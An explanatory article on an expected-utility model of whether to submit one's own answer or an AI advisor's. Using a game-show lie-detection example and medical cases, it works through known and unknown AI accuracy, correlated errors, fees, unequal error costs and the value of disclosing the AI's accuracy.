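# When to switch from your own answer to an AI advisor's: an expected-utility model with known and unknown AI accuracy

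## The choice and the terms used to describe it

AI systems advise people on cancer diagnoses, loan approvals, legal questions and many smaller matters. People often receive this advice after forming their own view, and when the two disagree, they must choose one. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study this choice as a problem of reliance. They ask how often people take the AI's answer and how often they would have done better to keep their own. The simplest formal model compares the person's chance of being right with the AI's.

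In *To Tell the Truth*, an American television game show that began in 1956, three contestants all claim to be the same person. The real one must answer the judges' questions truthfully, and the other two may lie. Suppose someone reads a transcript of the questioning and decides that Number Two is the real one, but an AI guesses Number Three. The reader must then submit one of these two answers, and earns $3 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave this choice to participants in a lie-detection experiment and used a small model of the choice to generate their predictions.

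The model uses three probabilities. A person's *own hit rate*, p_i, is the probability that their own answer is right, so someone who identifies the genuine contestant in 45 of every 100 transcripts has a hit rate of 0.45. *AI accuracy*, p_a, is the true probability that the AI's answer is right on the same kind of question. *Expected AI accuracy*, p_e, is the probability the person assigns to the AI being right when nobody has told them p_a, and it may be far from p_a. *Disclosure* means telling the person p_a before they choose. *Stated confidence* is the person's own estimate of p_i, which may also be wrong.

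All of these figures should be compared with chance. A random guess is right one time in three when there are three contestants, and one time in two when a question has two options. An accuracy of 40 per cent is therefore a little better than guessing on the game show and clearly worse than guessing on a true-or-false question. Both people and AI systems can score below chance, for instance on a batch of transcripts in which the liars happen to be more convincing than the genuine contestant.

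To *switch* is to submit the AI's answer in place of one's own when the two differ. Cases where the answers match are excluded because the payoff is the same either way. Excluding them does not change the difference in accuracy between the person and the AI. If the person has a hit rate of 0.4, the AI has an accuracy of 0.6, and their errors are independent, then only the AI is right on 36 per cent of transcripts and only the person is right on 16 per cent. The difference is 20 points, the same as between their overall rates. The two differences are equal however the errors overlap, because a transcript that both get right adds equally to both totals.

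The *switching rule* is to switch if the AI's known or expected accuracy exceeds one's own hit rate and to stay otherwise. In a *tie*, the two options look equally good, and the model allows either choice.

The *realised payoff* of a choice is the average payoff it brings, which depends on true accuracy rather than belief and so can differ from what the person expects. Suppose a person has a hit rate of 0.45 and believes the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, when it is right 20 per cent of the time. This person switches, expecting 0.7 × $3 = $2.10 per question, but collects $0.60 on average. Staying would have brought in $1.35. *Over-reliance* means switching more often than would maximise the expected payoff, as this person does, and *under-reliance* means switching less often than that. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that computing research tends to treat the two as too much or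 too little trust, without measuring either against a best possible rate of use.

### From expected utility to the chance of being right

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when you do not know what your choice will lead to. It gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, which measures how much you prefer that outcome to the others. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome given the act. The best act is the one with the highest expected utility, or any of those tied for the highest.

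The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, while leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The right choice can therefore depend on the spacing between utilities as well as their order. It doesn't depend on the unit or zero point, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which act has the higher expected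 utility.

The game-show choice is simpler than the walker's because it has only two outcomes. Let a right answer pay x and a wrong one pay y, with x greater than y, and let p be the probability that the submitted answer is right. Then

E(U) = p · u(x) + (1 − p) · u(y).

Since the unit and zero point are free, one can set u(x) = 1 and u(y) = 0. The second term vanishes and the first becomes p, which leaves

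E(U) = p.

The expected utility of an answer is its probability of being right. The umbrella example depended on how far the middle outcome lay from the best and the worst, but here there are only two outcomes, the prize for a right answer and the prize for a wrong one. A person who guesses at random among the three contestants has an expected utility of 1/3, and a person with a hit rate of 0.45 who submits their own answer has an expected utility of 0.45.

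In expected utility theory, a probability can be an objective chance or a degree of belief, and the model uses both. A person who has not learned p_a must use p_e to decide whether to switch. The realised payoff from switching depends on p_a, whether or not the person knew it.

### Why attitude to risk drops out

Choices about money normally depend on how a person feels about risk. In Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so it pays 10,000 on average. A rich man can sensibly buy the ticket, but a pauper can sensibly refuse it because the 9,000 ducats he already has matter far more to him than the 11,000 more he might gain. Most people are a bit like the pauper, and one might expect a cautious person to need a more accurate AI than a gambler before switching.

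They need the same one. Write q for the AI's chance of being right as the person sees it, which is p_a after disclosure and p_e without it. The gain in expected utility from switching is the expected utility of the AI's answer minus that of one's own:

[q · u(x) + (1 − q) · u(y)] − [p_i · u(x) + (1 − p_i) · u(y)] = (q − p_i) · [u(x) − u(y)].

The bracket on the far right is positive for anyone who would rather have the prize than not. Attitude to risk and the size of the prize can change the bracket's size but not its sign, so whether switching raises expected utility depends only on q − p_i. *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, a chapter in a handbook of experimental economics, states the general result that with two prizes, expected utility is linear in the chance of winning the larger one, whatever the shape of the utility function.

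The table below applies this to a person with a hit rate of 0.4 and an AI with an accuracy of 0.6, for three attitudes to risk. The last column adds an option that the model leaves out, a guaranteed $1.50 for submitting nothing.

| Attitude to risk | Utility of m dollars | Keep own answer | Take the AI's answer | Accuracy an answer needs to beat a certain $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √m | 0.69 | 1.04 | above 0.71 |
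| Neutral | m | 1.20 | 1.80 | above 0.50 |
| Risk-seeking | m² | 3.60 | 5.40 | above 0.25 |

The AI's answer is worth one and a half times the person's own in every row. The rows differ only in the last column, which introduces a third sum of money, $1.50. A cautious person would take the $1.50 over either answer, while a gambler would prefer the AI's answer, or even their own, to the $1.50.

This result assumes that people maximise expected utility, which real people often do not. Experimenters have long tried to use it by paying participants in chances at a single prize, which should make everyone behave as if neutral to risk. Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, tried the method on two standard tasks for measuring risk attitudes and found that, depending on the task, fewer than half of participants behaved that way.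 The switching decision is less demanding than those tasks. To get it right, a person only has to prefer a larger chance of $3 to a smaller chance of it, which does not require calculating expected utilities.

Most philosophical objections to expected utility theory matter little here. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, risk-aversion, and imprecise probabilities. A $3 prize doesn't raise the first two, and risk-aversion gives no one a reason to prefer a smaller chance of winning it. Imprecise probabilities are more of a concern, because someone who has never seen the AI work may not have a single value in mind for p_e.

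### What the model assumes

Bhattacharya and colleagues, three economists at the University of Utah and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, released the model in 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. The model uses textbook expected-utility mathematics. Its useful step is to distinguish p_i, p_e and p_a, so that one can ask what a person will do with and without disclosure and, separately, what the choice will earn.

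The model depends mostly on three assumptions. The strongest is that people know their own hit rate, p_i. The switching rule compares the AI's accuracy with p_i, but real people have only an impression of p_i, and in lie detection that impression seems to be poor. The paper cites an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy in which people tried to tell true from false statements on video. They did badly and were markedly overconfident. People like that will keep their own answer too often, even after learning the AI's exact accuracy.

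The model also assumes that the AI's answer is free, which is true in the experiment and roughly true for a chatbot that is already open on the screen. A fee would lower the value of switching and also make the person's attitude to risk matter again, because there would be four possible sums of money instead of two. If using the AI's answer cost 30 cents, the possible results would be $3 or nothing for the person's own answer, and $2.70 or a loss of 30 cents for the AI's.

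Finally, the person must submit either their own answer or the AI's. They cannot decline to answer, or choose the remaining contestant, even if the disagreement leads them to reread the transcript and they now find Number One the most plausible. Advice in ordinary life often works by prompting such a second look, but the model leaves this out.

The model also simplifies by considering a single transcript and holding its difficulty constant, so it uses one hit rate for the person and one for the AI. Someone who knows that a particular transcript is unusually easy for them has information that their average hit rate leaves out.

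### An older comparison: trust and self-confidence

Engineering psychologists had the core of this idea in the early 1990s, in work on automation in factories and cockpits. For the doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with each operator's standing bias accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) later defined preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence. Trust drifts towards the operator's current belief about the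 machine's capability, and self-confidence towards their current belief about their own. If the interface conveys both capabilities perfectly, the preference settles on the true difference between them, much as a person who knows p_a and p_i would compare the two. Unlike the switching rule, Gao and Lee's model has operators change over only when the difference passes a threshold, so they may leave a slightly better machine unused.

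Trust is vaguer than a probability. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as an attitude, distinct from the behaviour of relying on a machine. The review links trust that exceeds a system's capabilities to misuse, and trust that falls short of them to disuse. These terms are the forerunners of over-reliance and under-reliance. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed the later literature and concluded that trust and actual use are too weakly correlated for one to stand in for the other. In Patton's own experiments, however, people with higher trust in the automation relative to their self-confidence used it more.

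People may not give equal weight to the two sides of the comparison. In the model, raising p_e by ten points favours switching as much as lowering p_i by ten points. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main factor in whether people handed a task over, and that self-confidence mattered less.

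## When the AI's accuracy is known

A person who knows the AI's accuracy chooses between a known chance p_a of winning the prize with the AI's answer and a known chance p_i with their own. They should switch if p_a is greater than p_i, stay if it is smaller, and do either if they are equal. Someone who is right 45 per cent of the time should therefore take the answers of an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time and ignore those of an AI that is right 40 per cent of the time.

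The rule is all-or-nothing, so a person should switch on every disagreement even if the AI is only slightly more accurate. Someone who switches on a random fraction r of disagreements is right with probability p_i + r(p_a − p_i), which lies between the two accuracies. With a hit rate of 0.45 and an AI accuracy of 0.6, switching half the time gives 0.525, while switching every time gives 0.6.

### What a more accurate AI changes

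Suppose the AI improves and the person knows its accuracy before and after. Bhattacharya and colleagues distinguish five cases, depending on where the old and new accuracies lie relative to the person's hit rate. The table illustrates them for a person with a hit rate of 0.4 and a prize of $3.

| AI accuracy | Compared with own hit rate | Choice before | Choice after | Change in average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
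| 0.2 to 0.3 | Below, still below | Stay | Stay | None |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Below, then equal | Stay | Either | None |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Equal, then above | Either | Switch | +$0.60 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Above, still above | Switch | Switch | +$0.30 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Below, then above | Stay | Switch | +$0.60 |

In the last row, the AI's accuracy rises by 40 percentage points, but the payoff rises by only 60 cents, the value of 20 points. The first 20 points add nothing to the payoff because they only bring the AI's accuracy up to that of the person, who was already ignoring its advice.

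Bhattacharya and colleagues draw two predictions from these cases. When a known p_a rises, the person never becomes less inclined to switch, and their chance of submitting a correct answer never falls. Both may stay the same, so if an experiment finds that people don't switch more often to a more accurate AI, the reason may only be that both versions' accuracies were above p_i or both were below it.

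The number of switches is also a poor measure of how much people gain. When the AI's accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the person behaves as before but earns 30 cents more per question. When it rises from 0.2 to 0.4, they may go from never switching to always switching and earn nothing extra.

### What access to the AI is worth

Without the AI, the person is right with probability p_i. With an AI of known accuracy they can use whichever source is better, so they are right with probability max(p_i, p_a). The value of access is the difference:

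max(p_i, p_a) − p_i.

The gain from having the AI's advice is zero if the AI is no better than the person, and p_a − p_i, the difference between their accuracies, if it is better. The gain is never negative, because a person who knows that the AI is worse can ignore it.

The same AI is worth most to the people who are worst at the task. If it is right 60 per cent of the time and the prize for a correct answer is $3, access is worth 75 cents a question to someone who is right 35 per cent of the time alone, 15 cents to someone who is right 55 per cent of the time, and nothing to someone who is right 65 per cent of the time. With the AI, the first two people are both right 60 per cent of the time, although one was much better than the other without help.

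Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, call the better of the two solo scores the "rational baseline", the highest score someone can get if they must always follow the same source. To beat it, they need some way to tell in which disagreements the AI is likely to be right.

When the person and the AI are equally accurate, access to the AI is worth nothing, and no choice between them loses anything. If both are right 40 per cent of the time, a person who always stays, always switches or tosses a coin will also be right 40 per cent of the time. When the AI is only slightly more accurate, never switching loses little. If the person is right 40 per cent of the time and the AI 42 per cent, it costs the person 6 cents a question. If the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, it costs 60 cents. Both cases are under-reliance, and counting missed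 switches would not distinguish them, so Guo and colleagues measure mistakes in reliance by the payoff they lose. They note that if neither source's answers carried any information about the truth, every level of reliance from 0 to 100 per cent would do about equally badly.

### Why the rule survives correlated answers

Overall accuracy may overstate how reliable the AI is when its answer differs from the person's, which is the only time the choice between them matters. A persuasive liar may also fool both the person and the AI, making their errors far from independent.

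Neither point affects the rule. Let d be the probability that both answers are right, b the probability that only the person's is right, and c the probability that only the AI's is right. Then

p_i = d + b and p_a = d + c,

and subtracting the first from the second gives

p_a − p_i = c − b.

Always staying and always switching give different results only when the answers differ. Switching does better on a share c of all questions, and staying does better on a share b. With three or more options, the two answers may differ and both be wrong, in which case neither policy does better. The advantage of switching is c − b, which equals p_a − p_i. A stronger correlation between the errors makes d larger but reduces b and c by the same amount, so the advantage doesn't change.

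Statisticians have used this fact since 1947, when Quinn McNemar published a test for comparing two proportions measured on the same cases. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted the test to check whether a language model loses accuracy when engineers make it cheaper to run. They discard every question that both versions get right or both get wrong. The cheaper version is less accurate if and only if it gets more than half of the remaining questions wrong.

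Real decisions have the same structure. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) tabulates who was right in seven clinical studies. In one, radiologists judged knee scans before seeing a simulated AI's output. Of 1,548 judgements, only the AI was right in 284 and only the radiologist in 223. The difference of 61 is 3.9 per cent of the total, which matches the gap between the AI's overall accuracy (80.2 per cent) and the radiologists' (76.3 per cent). In a study of ulcerative colitis, only the clinician was right in 635 of 4,336 judgements and only the AI in 519, so under the rule those clinicians should keep their own answers.

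With more than two options, the more accurate source can be wrong in most disagreements. Suppose a game-show judge has a hit rate of 0.4, an AI has an accuracy of 0.45, and their errors are independent and fall equally on the two impostors. They disagree on 65.5 per cent of transcripts. The AI is right in 41 per cent of these disagreements, the judge in 34 per cent, and neither in the other 25 per cent. The judge would do better to switch, though noticing that the AI is usually wrong when it contradicts them might lead them to stay.

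### An example with two options

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the person is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of questions and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent. Only the AI is right on 24 per cent, and only the person on 14 per cent.

The person and the AI therefore disagree on 38 per cent of questions, and the AI is right in 24/38, or about 63 per cent, of these disagreements. That is down from 80 per cent overall, but the person's accuracy falls further, from 70 per cent to 37. On the 62 per cent of questions where they agree, their shared answer is right 56/62, or about 90 per cent, of the time.

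The next table keeps both accuracies fixed and varies how far the errors overlap.

| Overlap of errors | Questions with a disagreement | AI right when they disagree | Shared answer right | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 100% | 10 points |
| Independent | 38% | 63% | 90% | 10 points |
| Moderate | 26% | 69% | 84% | 10 points |
| As large as possible | 10% | 100% | 78% | 10 points |

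The more the person's errors overlap with the AI's, the less their agreement should reassure the person. If the errors never coincide, a shared answer is certain to be right. If they overlap as much as possible, agreement raises the chance that the person is right only from 70 per cent to 78. The gain from switching is the same in every row.

In practice, people and AI models often make errors on the same questions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports positive correlations between the errors of people and language models in two sets of forecasting data, one of them quite strong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority answer of a few people with that of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions ranging from factual recall to detecting deception. The people were right 49.9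 per cent of the time and the model 68.9 per cent. If their errors had been independent, only the people would have been right on about 15.5 per cent of questions, but this happened on 8.9 per cent. One source of overlap is that some questions are hard for both. On the hardest set, an exam called Humanity's Last Exam, the people scored 12.5 per cent and the model 19.3 per cent.

Correlation matters much more to someone who wants to beat both sources by combining their answers. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit for methods that combine answers using confidence. If both members of a team are right 80 per cent of the time, such a method can outperform them only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8.

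The switching rule picks the better of two policies, always staying and always switching, but a person who knows more than the two accuracies may have a third policy that beats both. Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, give an example for questions where one answer is more common than the other. Suppose that 70 per cent of statements are true, and that the person and the AI make independent errors and are each equally good at recognising true and false statements. On the 38 per cent of statements where they disagree, the AI is right 63 per cent of the time, but answering "true" is right 70 per cent of the time. Answering "true" whenever they disagree raises overall accuracy to 82.6 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for always switching.

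This policy needs the base rate and some knowledge of how the errors are related. Without these, mixing the two sources is risky. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied two-option questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability, so events it rates at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. They proved that any fixed method of combining these probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. It can safely follow the other party only when that party is completely certain, because calibration then guarantees that it is right. A person who knows only p_i and p_a therefore has good reason to pick one source and stick to it.

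### When switching has a cost

Now suppose that submitting the AI's answer costs 30 cents and a right answer still pays $3. Someone who wants the highest average earnings compares 3p_a − 0.30 with 3p_i, so switching pays only if

p_a − p_i > 0.30/3 = 0.10.

If switching costs 30 cents and a right answer earns $3 more than a wrong one, switching is better only when the AI's accuracy is more than 10 percentage points higher than the person's. At exactly 10 points, switching and not switching are equally good. In general, the required advantage is the cost of switching divided by the difference between the payoffs for a right and a wrong answer. If the prize were $30, the same 30 cents would require an advantage of only one point.

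The AI's advantage has to be measured on the questions where the person pays. If the person is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, again with two options and independent errors, always using the AI's answers brings ten more right answers over 100 questions, worth $30. If the AI charges 30 cents for every question, the fees also come to $30 and the person gains nothing. If it charges only when the person replaces their own answer with a different one, the person pays on the 38 questions where the two disagree. The fees then come to 38 × $0.30 = $11.40, which leaves a gain of $18.60. On those 38 questions the AI is right about 63 per cent of the time and the person 37 per cent, so the AI's advantage is 26 points, more than the 10 points needed to cover the fee.

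A fee also makes the decision depend on attitude to risk again, but caution does not always raise the advantage the AI needs. Consider a cautious person who starts with $1 and whose utility is the square root of the money they end up with. If their hit rate is 0.4, the AI's accuracy must exceed theirs by almost 12 percentage points before its answer is worth 30 cents to them. If their hit rate is 0.7, the required advantage is about 9 points, which is less than a risk-neutral person would need. The fee matters more to the cautious person after a loss, when they have only their original dollar, so it deters them less when they are likely to win.

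von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, charged a real fee with the same proportions. Participants earned £0.50 for correctly judging whether a written statement about someone's weekend plans was true, and could pay £0.05 to see an algorithm's verdict first. Unaided participants were right 46.5 per cent of the time and the algorithm 66.9 per cent, so following it was worth about 10 pence to an average participant, twice the fee. Only 31 per cent asked for it. Nobody had told them the algorithm's accuracy, however, so their reluctance may reflect low expectations of it.

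In ordinary work the cost often falls on the other option, because working out one's own answer takes time. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model a person who can either accept an AI's recommendation or solve the problem themselves at a cost λ. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −β. If the person is right with probability a when they do the work, they should accept the recommendation whenever its chance of being right is at least

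a − λ/(1 + β).

This is the 30-cent calculation with the sign reversed, since 1 + β is the difference between the payoffs for a right and a wrong answer. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, even someone who never makes mistakes should accept a recommendation that is 75 per cent likely to be right. If β = 9, which makes mistakes much worse, the recommendation needs to be 95 per cent likely to be right. On the game show, the person saves no work by accepting the AI's guess, because they have already done the work by the time they see it.

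Pride and blame can also affect the choice. In Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model, the decision-maker may enjoy being right when the AI is wrong, which favours staying, and may find it worse to be wrong alone than wrong alongside the AI, which favours switching. When the answers differ, the person switches if the odds that the AI is right exceed the ratio of two gains. The first is the gain from being right alone instead of wrong with the AI, and the second is the gain from being right with the AI instead of wrong alone. If errors are independent and the person's accuracy is 0.7 and the AI's is 0.8, the odds are 24 to 14, or about 1.7 to 1. A person for whom the first gain is twice the second will therefore stay, which maximises their utility but produces fewer right answers than switching would.

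### When some errors are worse than others

The switching rule compares your chance of being right with the AI's, so it assumes that every wrong answer is equally bad. In medicine this is rarely true. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A doctor misses 40 of them and raises 60 false alarms, while an AI misses 10 and raises 110 false alarms. Suppose also that one miss does as much harm as ten false alarms.

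| Who decides | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | Total harm, counted in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 40 | 60 | 90% | 460 |
| AI | 10 | 110 | 88% | 210 |
| Nobody: call every patient healthy | 100 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |

The doctor makes 100 errors and the AI makes 120, so the switching rule means staying with the doctor, even though the AI does less than half as much harm. A hit rate can mean little when most patients are healthy. In the last row, calling everyone healthy without an examination matches the doctor's hit rate.

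The rule fails here because it was derived by assuming that all right answers have the same utility and all wrong answers have the same utility. Misses and false alarms can do different amounts of harm, and a single probability of being right doesn't distinguish between them. The person should compare expected harm instead. Switching from the doctor to the AI avoids 30 misses and adds 50 false alarms, so the AI is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 50/30, or about 1.7, times as harmful as a false alarm. The argument about disagreements still holds if each error is weighted by its harm, because matching answers do the same harm whoever gives them.

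How many false alarms a miss is worth is a medical judgement, and doctors differ about it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidance often recommends advanced surgery at a probability of 10 per cent or more. Using that threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated, which implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5 and 40 per cent, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to 1.5. If the same range applied to the 1,000 patients, the AI would be the better choice across nearly all of it, and the doctor would be slightly better at the very bottom.

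Van Calster and colleagues advise against judging medical models by plain accuracy and recommend a measure such as net benefit. Net benefit is the share of patients correctly treated minus the share treated unnecessarily, with the second share multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss. If a miss is as harmful as ten false alarms, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 60 − 60/10 = 54 for the doctor, 90 − 110/10 = 79 for the AI, and zero for calling everyone healthy.

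To make this choice, a patient or a hospital would need to know the AI's miss rate, its false-alarm rate and the share of patients who are ill, not just its overall accuracy of 88 per cent. Suppose the doctor and the AI keep the same error rates, and a miss is still ten times as bad as a false alarm, but they work in a screening programme where only 10 people in 1,000 are ill. The doctor now misses 4 and raises 66 false alarms, for a total harm of 106. The AI misses 1 and raises 121 false alarms, for a total of 131, so the doctor becomes the better choice.

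## When the AI's accuracy is unknown, and what disclosure is worth

People who consult an AI often have no such figures. They may not even know how often it is right overall, and then their guess, p_e, takes the place of p_a in the comparison. If a right answer again has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, the person expects

E(U) = p_e from switching, and

E(U) = p_i from staying.

They switch if p_e is greater than p_i, stay if it is smaller, and do either if the two are equal.

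The AI's true accuracy does not affect this choice. If the developers double it without telling anyone, users make the same choice as before, but those who switch are now right twice as often. Bhattacharya and colleagues distinguish three cases. The table shows the results for a person with a hit rate of 0.35, a $3 prize, and an AI whose accuracy rises unannounced from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Expected AI accuracy | Choice, before and after | Right before | Right after | Change in average payoff |
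|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Stay | 35% | 35% | None |
| Exactly 0.35 | Either | 35% if they stay, 20% if they switch | 35% if they stay, 60% if they switch | None, or +$1.20 |
| Above 0.35 | Switch | 20% | 60% | +$1.20 |

If the person had known both accuracies, the same improvement would have been worth only 75 cents a question, because they would have ignored the AI while it was right 20 per cent of the time. Someone who switches without this knowledge gains more, because they were losing 45 cents a question before the improvement.

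Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore predict that when accuracy is hidden, people switch to a good AI as often as to a bad one, and that a rise in p_a never lowers the share of correct answers they submit. Finding equal switching rates would not show that people are indifferent to the AI's quality, since they had no way to act on it.

The first prediction assumes that p_e stays fixed when p_a changes, which may not hold if people learn the AI's accuracy from feedback. Without feedback, people can judge the AI partly by how often it agrees with them, but this helps only those who are good at the task. If errors on the game show are independent and split equally between the two impostors, a person with a hit rate of 0.35 agrees with an AI of accuracy 0.2 on 33 per cent of transcripts and with an AI of accuracy 0.6 on 34 per cent, a difference too small to notice. A person with a hit rate of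 0.8 agrees with the same two AIs on 24 and 52 per cent of transcripts.

### Disappointment and loss

Take the same person, with a hit rate of 0.35, and suppose they expect the AI to be right 60 per cent of the time when it is right 20 per cent of the time. They switch, and two quite different subtractions describe how badly this turns out:

p_e − p_a = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40,

p_i − p_a = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15.

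Their disappointment is the difference between what they expected to earn from the AI's answer and what they got. Their loss is the difference between what they would have earned by staying with their own answer and what they got. They expected $1.80 a question and received $0.60, a disappointment of $1.20. Staying would have earned them $1.05, so switching cost them 45 cents a question. They could not have earned the other 75 cents, because neither answer paid more than $1.05 on average.

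The loss doesn't depend on how optimistic the person was, provided they were optimistic enough to switch. Someone who expected 40 per cent from this AI would overestimate its accuracy by 20 points, and someone who expected 95 per cent would overestimate it by 75, but both would lose 15 points by switching.

A switcher's disappointment equals their loss plus the positive amount p_e − p_i, so a switcher who loses is always disappointed by more than they lose. But a switcher can also be disappointed without losing anything. If the AI is right half the time, the person who expected 60 per cent is disappointed by 10 points but has gained 15 by switching. It would be a mistake for them to stop using the AI because it fell short of their expectations.

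People who stay with their own answers when they should switch get no such warning. Someone who is right 35 per cent of the time will stay if they expect the AI to be right 30 per cent of the time, even if it is actually right 60 per cent of the time. Their own accuracy matches what they expected, so they can't see from their results that switching would raise it by 25 percentage points. To find out, they would have to track how often the AI's rejected answers were right.

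### Ties in belief

A person who expects the AI to be exactly as accurate as they are has no reason to prefer either answer. If they are right about the AI, the two answers are equally likely to be correct, and it doesn't matter which one they choose.

A person who misjudges the AI's accuracy can lose money whether they switch or not. Suppose their own accuracy (p_i) is 0.35 and they believe the AI's (p_e) is the same. If the AI's accuracy is actually 0.2, switching to its answer costs them 45 cents a question on average. If it is actually 0.6, keeping their own answer costs them 75 cents.

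Ties of this kind may be fairly common, since people tend to think about chances in round numbers. Someone who feels about 60 per cent sure of an answer, and thinks an AI is right about 60 per cent of the time, is indifferent between the two whatever the true figures are. Something trivial can then settle the choice, such as which answer appears first on the screen or a dislike of changing one's mind. This is harmless if the two really are equally accurate, but if the person only believes they are, it can do as much harm as a firm preference for the worse one. Tossing a coin for each question would halve the loss from the wrong policy, but also halve the benefit of the right one.

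### How disclosure changes the choice

Disclosure replaces p_e with p_a in the person's comparison. Bhattacharya and colleagues list eleven cases that together cover all thirteen possible rankings of p_i, p_e and p_a, including ties. The cases fall into three groups, depending on whether disclosure leaves the choice unchanged, moves the person towards the AI or moves them away from it.

| Effect of disclosure | Ranking | Choice without disclosure | Choice with disclosure | Gain |
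|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (5 cases) | p_e and p_a both below p_i | Stay | Stay | 0 |
| | p_e and p_a both above p_i | Switch | Switch | 0 |
| | All three equal | Either | Either | 0 |
| Towards the AI (3 cases) | p_e < p_i < p_a | Stay | Switch | p_a − p_i |
| | p_e = p_i < p_a | Either | Switch | p_a − p_i if they would have stayed, otherwise 0 |
| | p_e < p_i = p_a | Stay | Either | 0 |
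| Away from the AI (3 cases) | p_a < p_i < p_e | Switch | Stay | p_i − p_a |
| | p_a < p_i = p_e | Either | Stay | p_i − p_a if they would have switched, otherwise 0 |
| | p_a = p_i < p_e | Switch | Either | 0 |

The first two rows stand for two cases each, because Bhattacharya and colleagues separate people who overestimate the AI from people who don't.

Disclosing the AI's accuracy is certain to bring a gain in only two of the eleven cases, where the person's own accuracy lies strictly between the AI's expected and actual accuracy. In two more, the person expected the AI to be exactly as accurate as they are, so whether they gain depends on how they would have broken the tie. In another two, disclosure can change the person's choice but not the payoff, because the AI is exactly as accurate as they are.

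The paper's written predictions have looser conditions than its table. Bhattacharya and colleagues predict that disclosure makes people less inclined to switch whenever p_a is below p_e and no higher than p_i. This covers someone who is right 35 per cent of the time and expects 30 per cent from an AI that is right 20 per cent of the time. That person would already keep their own answer, so disclosure doesn't change their choice. The prediction also needs p_e to be at least as high as p_i, and the opposite prediction needs p_e to be no higher than p_i.

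### How much disclosure gains

A person who knows the AI's accuracy is right with probability max(p_i, p_a), as before. Without disclosure, they are right with probability p_a if they expect the AI to be better than they are, and p_i if they expect it to be worse. The gain from disclosure is the difference:

max(p_i, p_a) − p_a if they would have switched,

max(p_i, p_a) − p_i if they would have stayed.

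The first line equals p_i − p_a if the AI is the worse source, the second equals p_a − p_i if the AI is the better source, and each is zero otherwise. So, leaving aside ties in belief, the gain from disclosure is the distance between p_a and p_i if p_i lies between p_e and p_a, and zero otherwise. For a person who would have stayed with their own answer, this gain equals the value of access to an AI of known accuracy, because without disclosure they would not have used the AI.

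A person with a hit rate of 0.35 who expects the AI's accuracy to be 0.6 gains 15 percentage points from disclosure if its true accuracy is 0.2, and nothing if it is 0.4 or 0.6. If the person expects 0.3 instead, disclosure adds nothing when the true accuracy is 0.2, 5 points when it is 0.4, and 25 points when it is 0.6.

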